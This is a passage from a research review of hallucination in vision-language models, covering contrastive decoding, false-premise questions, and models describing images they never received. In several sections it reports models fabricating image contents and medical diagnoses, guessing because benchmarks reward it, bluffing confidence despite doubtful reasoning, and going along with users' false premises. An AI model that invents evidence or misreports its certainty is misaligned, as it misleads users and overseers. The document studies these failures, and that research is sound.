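On the adversarial questions in POPE, LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.6%, compared with 77.3% for the noisy-image method. The published averages imply that the model also answered yes for more absent objects, roughly 30% instead of 24%. Its accuracy still rose because it correctly answered yes for more of the objects that were present, about 87% instead of 78%.

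### Do the gains come from better use of the image?

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucinations. In their tests, noisy images made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "no" more often. Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores the model gives with the noisy image, so it pushed the final answers toward "yes". In their setup, the model had been answering "yes" too rarely on COCO images, so this shift raised its accuracy.

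To show that a gain of this size needs no better use of the image, they tried two sham methods. One added a request to answer yes if possible. The other changed the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close. The table gives accuracy on COCO images, with the share of yes answers in brackets:

| Method | Random questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 87.1% (39.2%) | 83.6% (42.6%) |
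| Contrast with noisy image | 88.6% (46.4%) | 81.9% (53.1%) |
| Sham: request for yes | 87.6% (40.2%) | 83.7% (44.0%) |
| Sham: close calls become yes | 89.6% (44.2%) | 83.6% (50.1%) |

The second sham method beat contrastive decoding on both sets of questions. On adversarial questions about images from a different collection, GQA, the model already answered yes 54.0% of the time. Contrastive decoding raised that rate to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

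A shift toward yes can't explain better captions, which Yin and colleagues instead trace to the plausibility constraint. Many studies compare contrastive decoding with random sampling, in which a model sometimes picks an unlikely word. If the correct answer is "no" and the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, sampling will produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes every word less than a tenth as likely as the top word, which here means any word below 9.12%, so the model always answers "no". The noisy image plays no part in this improvement, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, would give the same result.

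Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended this test to newer models. These are the shares of captions with an invented object:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with contrast and constraint | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
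| Sampling with constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

For all three models, the constraint worked better without the contrast, and plain greedy decoding worked best.

They also checked whether the contrast specifically targets hallucinations. On POPE, it moved LLaVA-1.5's wrong yes answers further toward yes in 96.5% of cases, and the average shift was almost as large as for correct yes answers. Adding the same constant, which contains no information about any image, to the yes score for every question gave 86.86% accuracy, higher than greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods they tested. However, the comparison of right and wrong answers covered only questions the model had answered yes, so it could not show whether the contrast helps with objects the model had missed.

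Chen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but defend some versions of the method. They measured how often a model answered yes for objects that were present and for objects that were absent. The last column shows the sensitivity calculated from those rates, which rises only if the model gets better at telling present objects from absent ones.

| Source of the contrast | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects | $d'$ |
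|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 8.1% | 2.05 |
| Noisy image (VCD) | 76.6% | 10.4% | 1.99 |
| Misleading instruction (ICD) | 72.9% | 7.0% | 2.08 |
| Least important image tokens (SID) | 78.3% | 8.9% | 2.13 |
| Image representation altered using attention (AvisC) | 76.0% | 7.0% | 2.18 |

Contrast with a noisy image mainly made models answer yes more often. With AvisC, models identified more of the present objects and accepted fewer absent ones. A uniform shift toward yes could not do both. The improvement is small, but it shows that the criticism does not apply equally to every version.

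Chen and colleagues avoided yes-or-no answers by building a test from 2,000 COCO images, with five possible objects for each. They compared the scores for present and absent objects before and after the contrast, without the plausibility constraint. Some methods consistently favored the present objects. Others made large changes that were more often wrong, and a stronger contrast made them worse.

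According to *Lost in Contrast* (2026), contrastive decoding can also turn an abstention into a wrong answer when a prompt allows the model to decline, because the contrast subtracts the model's response to that instruction too.

The criticism weakens one argument that language priors cause hallucination. Researchers had reasoned that if subtracting the prior reduces errors, the prior must have caused them. With the noisy-image method, the reduction seems to come mostly from something other than subtracting the prior. The results on altered logos and animals do not depend on this argument.

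### Questions that take an absent object for granted

Expectations can also come from the user. *When Prompts Override Vision* tests this with a benchmark called HalluScope, which is unrelated to Jin and colleagues' work of the same name. The benchmark has two sets of 3,000 COCO images, with four questions about each image. For a picture of a baseball game, three questions ask whether the image contains a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated to the scene) and a baseball cap (absent but plausible). The fourth is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" To answer correctly, a model has to point out that there is no cap.

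These are the shares of correct answers for the set based on COCO's own object labels:

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Absent object taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
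| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |

The last two columns concern the same objects in the same images, so only the question differs. LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied 54.6% of the plausible objects when asked about them directly, but it rejected only 6.3% when the question was worded as if they were there. For at least 48% of the images, it answered the direct question correctly but did not reject the false premise. The same calculation gives at least 17% for Qwen2.5-VL and 23% for InternVL3.5. This is strong evidence that wording can cause a hallucination even when the model can recognize that the object is absent.

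The drop in scores from unrelated to plausible objects is harder to interpret. The paper attributes it to learned co-occurrence and treats the high scores on the other objects as proof that the models' vision is good enough. But a baseball cap is easier than a statue to confuse with something in a baseball scene. Software also decided which objects were absent, and it is most likely to have missed plausible ones. In the baseball example, the object detector originally reported a cap, but a later check removed it.

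The fourth question also requires the model to correct the user without being asked. The model can answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, but a question about a logo calls for the logo's name. Training data such as Goyal and colleagues' balanced dataset gave models little practice at making such corrections.

Text-only models have a similar weakness. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites research linking it to anchoring (relying too much on information in the prompt) and sycophancy (going along with a user's assumptions despite evidence against them). HalluScope can't separate the two effects, because its prompts both mention the absent object and suggest that the user believes it is there. A prompt that mentioned a baseball cap without implying that the image contained one would help distinguish them.

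## Why do models describe missing images, and does longer reasoning help?

The simplest way to test how much a model depends on an image is to leave the image out. Many LVLMs still describe one in detail, without expressing doubt. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a description a mirage. Training is a likely cause, because it can reward correct guesses and may never show a model what to do when the right image is missing. Developers have greatly reduced mirages by changing this training, though one company's mirage rates later rose again. Longer reasoning alone does not prevent mirages.

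In a mirage, there is no image for the description to contradict, unlike when a model invents a bench in a real photograph. The description can even be right, as when a model reports no fracture in an X-ray it never received and the patient's bone is intact. If a model can write a convincing description without an image, then such a description is weak evidence that the model used an image it did receive.

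### Questions without their images

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, circuits and license plates. They sent the questions to models without any images and didn't mention that the images were missing. When a question could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

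The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described an image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate with the number "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the celestial object in the image, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon and GPT-4.1 Saturn.

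Small additions to the prompt raised the mirage rate. With a standing instruction to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply. Chat apps produced mirages less often than the same companies' models did through the developer interface, but adding that line largely removed the difference.

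These additions weaken the test, because the line about attachments is false and the instruction implies that there is something to see. Some of the increase may come from models accepting the prompt's premise, as happened when models described the logo on a nonexistent baseball cap. The rate for the questions without these additions is better evidence, but it depends on automatic grading by GPT-5. Any answer that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage, even if it described nothing.

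Mirages could do the most harm in medicine, where a model might give a diagnosis after an image fails to upload. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered both, and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers call this a bias toward disease. However, the prompt asked for a "final diagnosis" and stated that there was an attachment, which may have made the model more likely to name a disease.

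### How much of a benchmark score survives?

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard tests of image and video understanding. They calculated a "mirage score" for each model and test:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The average for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests toward the top.

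Lucky guesses inflate these scores. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model answered 70% correctly with the scans and 50% correctly by guessing at random without them, its mirage score would be 71%.

The prompts for several of the tests also included the instruction "You MUST select exactly one answer", so a model could not decline to answer without disobeying it. The scores are therefore better evidence of how predictable the tests are than of how readily models make things up.

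To see how well a model could do by relying on predictability alone, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a language model that cannot accept images. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, the model beat all the leading LVLMs in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

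This is strong evidence that a high ReXVQA score does not require vision. It is weaker evidence about how other models get their scores, because the text-only model was trained on questions from the same source. Some other models may still use similar patterns, since Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on two other tests when the prompt merely named the test.

### Removing the questions that need no image

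Asadi and colleagues propose a way to clean an existing test, called B-Clean:

1. Run every model under comparison on the test without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the test's patterns and remove the questions it can answer too.
4. Run the models on the remaining questions with the images.

They applied it, without the optional third step, to MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscope images). This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each test, leaving 428, 514 and 240 respectively. The first column of percentages is calculated from the published counts of correct answers.

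| Test | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
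| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

The paper states that for every model and test, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. These counts contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro on two tests. On MedXpertQA-MM, for instance, the model scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts may come from a different run, but they suggest that the strongest of the three models depended on the images more than the summary implies.

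Luck also explains much of what B-Clean removes. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of the questions, so B-Clean would discard about half of a test even if the text contained no clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues accept that a high removal rate does not make a test bad, and they advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures.

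The last column still helps show whether the models used the images. On every remaining question, each model's answer without the image was wrong, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. Picking at random would give about 20% on MicroVQA and 25% on MMMU-Pro. The MicroVQA scores are close to 20%, so the images helped little if at all on these questions. The MMMU-Pro scores are far above 25%, which is good evidence that the models used those images.

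B-Clean also reversed the order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of the tests. The two models then differed by about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to show which is better.

### Why did telling a model to guess make it worse?

Developers often look for questions that need no image by telling a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with leaving the image out without saying so. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images in both conditions, but in one the prompt also said that the image had been removed and told the model to take its "best guess" and give a reason.

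Accuracy fell on all three tests when the model was warned that it was guessing. On MMMU-Pro, which has 30 subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. If the warning made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The model otherwise had the same information in both cases. To explain the result, Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two different ways. When it treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it treats the image as present, it makes up a plausible one and draws on patterns in the test that it would not otherwise use. For example, a question about a scan might resemble many training questions whose answer was a tumor. A model describing an imagined scan could reproduce that association, while one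 reasoning openly about probabilities might not.

But the prompts differed in more than whether they mentioned the missing image. The warning also asked for a written reason and contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still said to answer from the image. If GPT-5.1 had seen some of the test questions in training, any unfamiliar sentence could have made them harder to recall. A fairer comparison would add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the other prompt, or state that the image is missing without asking for a guess. The experiment also used only one model and one wording.

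Whatever the reason, a developer who screens questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that it can answer without the image.

### One failure or two?

The missing-image tests don't show whether models also do this when they have an image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of it in the internal vectors of Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. They ran each question with and without its image. They labeled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model responded that it could not answer. They left out the cases in between.

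These labels are only a rough guide. A model may call a banana yellow both with and without the picture, but giving the same answer doesn't mean it ignored the picture when it had one.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times so that the topic wouldn't reveal the label. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another did not, which gave them a pair of examples with the same image and almost the same question. They trained a probe on the model's vectors, recorded with the image present, to tell the two examples apart. Guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they also trained a simple classifier on the words of the answers.

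| Test | Ovis: probe | Ovis: words only | Qwen: probe | Qwen: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The vectors contained some information that the words did not, most clearly on VQA-RAD. Another probe used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, and was correct up to 97.4% of the time. But it may have done little more than detect refusals, because the vectors came from whole conversations, including the answers, and the label depended on whether the model refused to answer without the image.

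Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the question's text is enough to suggest an answer, and the model gives it without using visual information. In the other, the text is not enough, so the model forms something like a false image in its internal vectors and answers from that. They think VQA-RAD produces mostly the second kind, which would make its mirages more alike and easier for a probe to find.

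They offer two pieces of evidence. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers, against 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question's text helps a model find the right answer $a^*$:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

Here $Q$ is the real question and $Q_\emptyset$ is the uninformative "What is the answer?" If the question raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 60%, the PHI (Prior Harnessing Index) is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Ovis averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. On VQA-RAD, then, the question text made the right answer less likely on average, so something else would have to explain the model's correct answers.

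The evidence for two kinds of mirage is still weak. The three tests also differ in format and question length, which could affect how well a probe works. When the researchers trained probes only on the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions that seemed to need an image, accuracy stayed around 58%. If such questions produced a distinct kind of mirage, those probes should have done better. The researchers reply that models and people may need an image for different questions. They present the division as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing the vectors and seeing how the answers change.

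### When guessing earns more than declining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason why a model would answer when it has no image, and the reason applies to text as well. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is $p$, while declining scores zero, so guessing is never worse.

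Suppose a model has to answer 100 questions about charts it did not receive, and the wording alone lets it guess correctly 40% of the time. It will score about 40 by guessing and zero by asking for the charts. Now suppose that each wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. The expected score for a guess becomes

$$p - \lambda(1 - p)$$

which is positive only if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of one point, a guess that is right 40% of the time loses 0.2 points on average, and declining becomes the better choice. GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, so under the usual scoring it would earn nearly half a point for each missing image.

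Kalai and colleagues compare two models with the same knowledge. One indicates when it is uncertain and never makes things up, while the other always guesses. The second will score higher on most leaderboards, so developers who want high scores have a reason to prefer it. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests will not remove this incentive as long as the main tests penalize uncertainty.

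They also prove that pretraining can produce false statements even if the training text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. The number of limousines in a photograph is a similar case if the model's image vectors do not reveal it. Pretraining teaches the model to make plausible guesses, and the scoring of later tests gives developers little reason to train it to stop guessing.

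The scoring argument shows that guessing can raise a model's score, but not how much of any model's behavior comes from this incentive. Researchers would have to change the rewards and measure how the behavior changes.

### What happened when OpenAI rewarded honesty?

OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a test about charts, and counted how often models still gave confident answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), its earlier model o3 did so 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, though this was not a controlled comparison. OpenAI says that models trained to earn high rewards may learn to be overconfident or to lie about having completed a task, which is close to Kalai and colleagues' argument.

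According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including questions about images the company had removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. This fits the idea that rewards cause mirages, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, and the test closely resembles the training. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, the share of these questions caught rose only from 44% to 53%. GPT-5 was among the models that did badly on Phantom-0, so its good result with charts did not carry over to every kind of missing image.

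The improvement did not last either. In the system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports these rates of attempted answers when the CharXiv images were missing:

| Output rules in the prompt | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the strict rules. A model that may output only an integer cannot explain that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format. The strict rules can't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose by 20 points under lenient rules. Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of deceptive answers in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A model can therefore become more honest in most conversations while becoming less honest about missing images. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be comparable with these figures, since OpenAI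 appears to have changed the test.

Published figures for later models are harder to find. The safety tables in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) don't include a missing-image test. They do include HealthBench, a set of text conversations about health. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 in these conversations at asking for more context when information might be missing.

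### Training a model to decline

LVLMs usually learn from questions paired with the right image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that they are therefore not trained to respond to a blank or unrelated image, so they answer as if they had inferred the image's contents from the question. This explanation resembles the one for yes-bias, where models had been trained on things that were present and rarely on absent ones.

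Ten LVLMs were retrained in two stages. The first stage contrasts the correct image for a question with incorrect ones, using the same type of loss that trains CLIP to match images with text. Only small additions to the language model were trained. The models treated a blank or wrong image as valid evidence in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases before retraining and in 2.9% to 18.1% afterward.

Because the vision encoder did not change, the original encoder must already have provided enough information to detect most bad images. The models lacked training in how to respond to them. The result held for every model tested, which makes lack of training a convincing explanation, although a successful fix does not prove what caused the problem.

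Mirages about blank images disappeared. The remaining mirages mostly involved a wrong image of the right type, such as a different patient's chest X-ray. To reject such an image, a model has to notice that the image does not support the question, even though almost everything about it looks appropriate. The retrained models also refused to answer some questions whose images were suitable.

Another option is to check the image separately. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 LVLMs on 19,004 examples and found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. They then used a CLIP encoder to compare each question with parts of the image and withheld answers when the two did not match, which cut the rate to 7.5%. The check still made mistakes, correctly sorting 83.5% of examples into related images, unrelated images, and blank or noisy ones.

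### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reinforcement learning trains them to make those steps useful. In principle, extra steps give a model more chances to detect that an image is missing or that its initial interpretation was wrong. But each step becomes part of the input for the next. If a model writes early on that a scan has a bright spot, it may treat the spot as a fact in its diagnosis.

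OpenAI's results show that reasoning alone does not determine how often a model describes a missing image. o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all used reasoning on the CharXiv tests, yet their rates ranged from 9% to almost 89%. Differences in training and in the prompt clearly mattered a lot. Asadi and colleagues tested some of the GPT and Gemini models on Phantom-0 with extended reasoning and with reasoning turned off or set very low, and found high mirage rates in both cases.

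Longer reasoning also raised accuracy on the standard tests, whether or not the models had the images. A reasoning model may therefore score higher on a visual test partly because it is better at working out the answer from the text. To show that reasoning improves the use of images, researchers would have to compare how much it raises accuracy with the images and without them.

More reasoning effort did not always help. With the images missing, GPT-5 at its "high" setting sometimes got stuck in reasoning loops until it ran out of tokens. The researchers switched it to "medium" for those runs, which made no significant difference to accuracy in the cases they checked.

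Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal a mirage. When asked about a nonexistent brain scan, Gemini 3 Pro named the type of MRI, located a bright area in the left hemisphere, matched it to the area supplied by a particular artery and diagnosed a stroke. Each step follows from the one before. The text-only model trained on ReXVQA could write similar explanations, so a model can produce sensible visual reasoning without being able to see images.

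A model can also be more honest in its reasoning than in its answer. OpenAI notes that reinforcement learning may teach a model to sound confident even when its reasoning expresses doubt, because a successful bluff gets a high reward. OpenAI had another model monitor the reasoning in a large sample of ordinary conversations, and it flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. The flagged responses include many kinds of false claim, not only those about images, and about a fifth of the monitor's flags were wrong in an earlier check.

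Reasoning has not reliably helped when the image is present either. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did badly on Vo and colleagues' altered logos and animals. In *Hide to See*, the small Qwen3-VL model scored about the same on POPE before and after learning from a larger model's reasoning.

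## Is the failure in seeing the image or in using what was seen?

When an LVLM's description of a room includes a television that isn't there, the vision encoder may have missed the detail that would rule the television out, or the language model may have failed to use that detail. Encoders do miss some details, especially about how things are arranged, but researchers have often found the right answer in the image vectors of models that gave the wrong one. Estimates of how many hallucinations come from vision rather than language vary widely, partly because researchers define the two causes differently.

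### What the two explanations predict

If the encoder's output omits a detail, no later part of the model can recover it from the image. A probe trained on that output should then fail wherever the full model fails. A better encoder should reduce the errors, and retraining the language model should make little difference. If the error arises in the language model, the probe should succeed where the full model fails, and retraining the language model should help even with the same encoder.

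The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, because an encoder may represent a detail only faintly. A probe trained on many examples of a single distinction might detect the detail, while a language model that uses the same vectors for every kind of request might miss it.

### Image pairs that an encoder can hardly tell apart

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tests the encoder with images that look clearly different to people but nearly the same to CLIP, which LLaVA and many other models use. To find them, the researchers compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. They measured the similarity of two images' vectors, $a$ and $b$, as

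$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The two CLIP vectors were therefore less than about 18 degrees apart, and the two DINOv2 vectors more than 53 degrees.

The researchers used 150 of these pairs to build a test called MMVP, with simple questions such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%.

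A model can do worse than guessing on this test by giving the same answer for both images. The answers might match because the encoder represented the images too similarly to tell them apart, or because the model answered from the text alone, and the low scores are consistent with either explanation.

The researchers also sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation, counting and color, and had CLIP match images to short descriptions of each type. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do poorly on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. But with only nine types, a measured correlation of 0.7 could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and some types may be harder for any system. Larger encoders trained on more data improved on only two types, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". The largest, with five billion parameters, matched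 only a third of the pairs correctly.

Changing the encoder is a more direct test. The researchers trained LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 with image tokens from both CLIP and DINOv2:

| Model | Encoder and image width | MMVP | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP, 224 pixels | 5.5 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA | CLIP, 336 pixels | 6.0 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA | CLIP and DINOv2, 224 pixels | 16.7 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, 336 pixels | 24.7 | 85.9 |
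| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP and DINOv2, 224 pixels | 28.0 | 86.3 |

Adding DINOv2 tripled LLaVA's MMVP score. The extra image tokens alone can't explain this, because the 336-pixel version of CLIP produced even more tokens and barely helped. The encoder was therefore limiting the model on these images. However, the researchers had chosen the images because DINOv2 could tell them apart, which gave it an advantage. POPE scores also hardly changed.

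The table also contains evidence that the failure is in using what was seen. LLaVA-1.5 used the same type of CLIP encoder as the 336-pixel LLaVA, but with a newer language model and more varied instruction data. Its POPE score was almost 36 points higher, so most of the earlier model's errors on POPE did not come from details that CLIP had missed. The increase on MMVP is less informative because LLaVA-1.5's score of 24.7% is still no better than guessing.

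Completely replacing CLIP with DINOv2 raised LLaVA's MMVP score to 13.4 but lowered its instruction-following score from 81.8 to 68.5. DINOv2 did not learn from text, so its vectors may be harder for a language model to interpret. An encoder can capture a detail in a form that is hard for the language model to use.

### Smaller patches and fewer invented objects

Two years earlier, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, had compared encoders by connecting each one to the same small language model. They trained every combination on COCO captions, then tested it on COCO and on NoCaps, a collection with many objects that COCO does not label. These are the shares of captions with an invented object for four of the encoders:

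| Encoder | What it encodes | COCO | Unfamiliar objects in NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-152 | Regions found by an object detector | 12.9% | 41.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | Patches 32 pixels wide | 17.9% | 46.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patches 16 pixels wide | 14.7% | 42.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | Patches 14 pixels wide, larger network | 11.6% | 33.5% |

ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are almost the same size and were trained on the same data, but ViT-B/32 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches, while ViT-B/16 divides it into 196. The finer grid reduced hallucinations on both tests, which is good evidence that how an image is encoded affects hallucination. Zhai and colleagues later found a similar benefit when they gave LLaVA a higher-resolution encoder.

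Training made a bigger difference on unfamiliar objects. When Dai and colleagues first trained the ViT-L/14 model to write captions for three million web images, its hallucination rate on NoCaps fell from 33.5% to 14.5%. Training it to match those images with their captions, as CLIP does, left the rate at 33.8%. The improvement seems to have come from training the model to turn visual information into text.

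### How EAZY arrived at 80%

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that most invented objects come from a few misleading parts of the image. They examined attention in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5's language model, which receives 576 tokens for each image. When the model names a real object, most of its attention to the image goes to the tokens covering it, but when the model invents an object, the attention often goes to something similar. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 reported a television while attending mainly to a microwave, whose glass panel and white frame made it look a little like a television.

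To test whether such regions cause the errors, the researchers zeroed out the five tokens that received the most attention and had the model write the caption again. Across 200 COCO images that consistently led LLaVA-1.5 to hallucinate, this eliminated about 74% of the invented objects. Removing eight tokens eliminated about 80% of the invented objects but only 10% of the real ones.

This shows that many invented objects depend on a small part of the image. Real objects may survive simply because they cover more tokens, so enough evidence remains after a few are removed. The real objects that disappeared were mostly small or at the edge of the picture.

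Che and colleagues also erased the regions at three different stages. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.6% to 39.0% when they erased the regions from the original image, to 40.4% when they erased them from the encoder's output, and to 38.8% when they erased them from the language model's input. They conclude that the bias comes from the image and has little to do with the encoder or the connecting layer. But anything they erase from the image is also missing from every later stage. All three methods should work regardless of which component caused the error about the microwave.

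Their estimate of the causes comes from a separate experiment with noise:

1. They added random noise to each image until most of the visual information was gone, then had the model write a new caption.
2. About 80% of the original invented objects disappeared. They attributed these to "visual bias", which includes unclear images and a poor match between image and text vectors.
3. The other 20% remained. Of these, 43% also survived the removal of image tokens, and they attributed these to the language prior. This gives $0.20 \times 0.43 = 8.6\%$.
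4. They attributed the remaining 11.4% to other factors, such as unbalanced training data.

This method counts any error that depends on the image as visual, but the model's expectations can depend on the image too. In another of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 invented a baseball glove while attending to a baseball. A glove doesn't look much like a ball, so the model probably mentioned it because the two often appear together. Noise would hide the ball and remove the reason to mention a glove, so the method would count the glove as visual bias.

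Suppose a model invents 100 objects. In 30 cases it misrecognizes a similar object in the image, in 60 it adds an object that often accompanies something visible, and in 10 it would mention the object whatever the image showed. Adding noise to the image would remove the first two kinds of error, so the method would attribute 90% of the errors to vision, although the model misrecognized something in only 30 cases.

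Noise also made the captions shorter, so some objects may have disappeared only because the model wrote less. Most of the invented objects in the noisy captions were new, which Che and colleagues treat as more evidence of visual bias. But a model that invents new objects when noise hides almost everything in the image may well be relying on its language prior. The 80% is better understood as the share of LLaVA-1.5's invented objects that depended on the image in some way, measured on pictures chosen because they caused hallucinations.

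### Reading the answer from the encoder

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open LVLMs with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and matching points between images. In the matching task, a model chooses which of four points corresponds to a reference point. To test the encoder alone, researchers pick the point whose vector is most similar to the reference point's. The encoders did well, but the full models did much worse, often scoring close to chance. The full models' choices also resembled the ones they made without an image.

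The researchers then tested three possible reasons:

- The visual information might fade as it passes through the model. But probes at every layer were about as accurate as probes on the encoder.
- The prompt might be unclear. They trained up to ten additional vectors to put before the prompt, which helped only a little.
- The language model might not use the information. They fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting layer and the language model separately, and fine-tuning the language model helped most.

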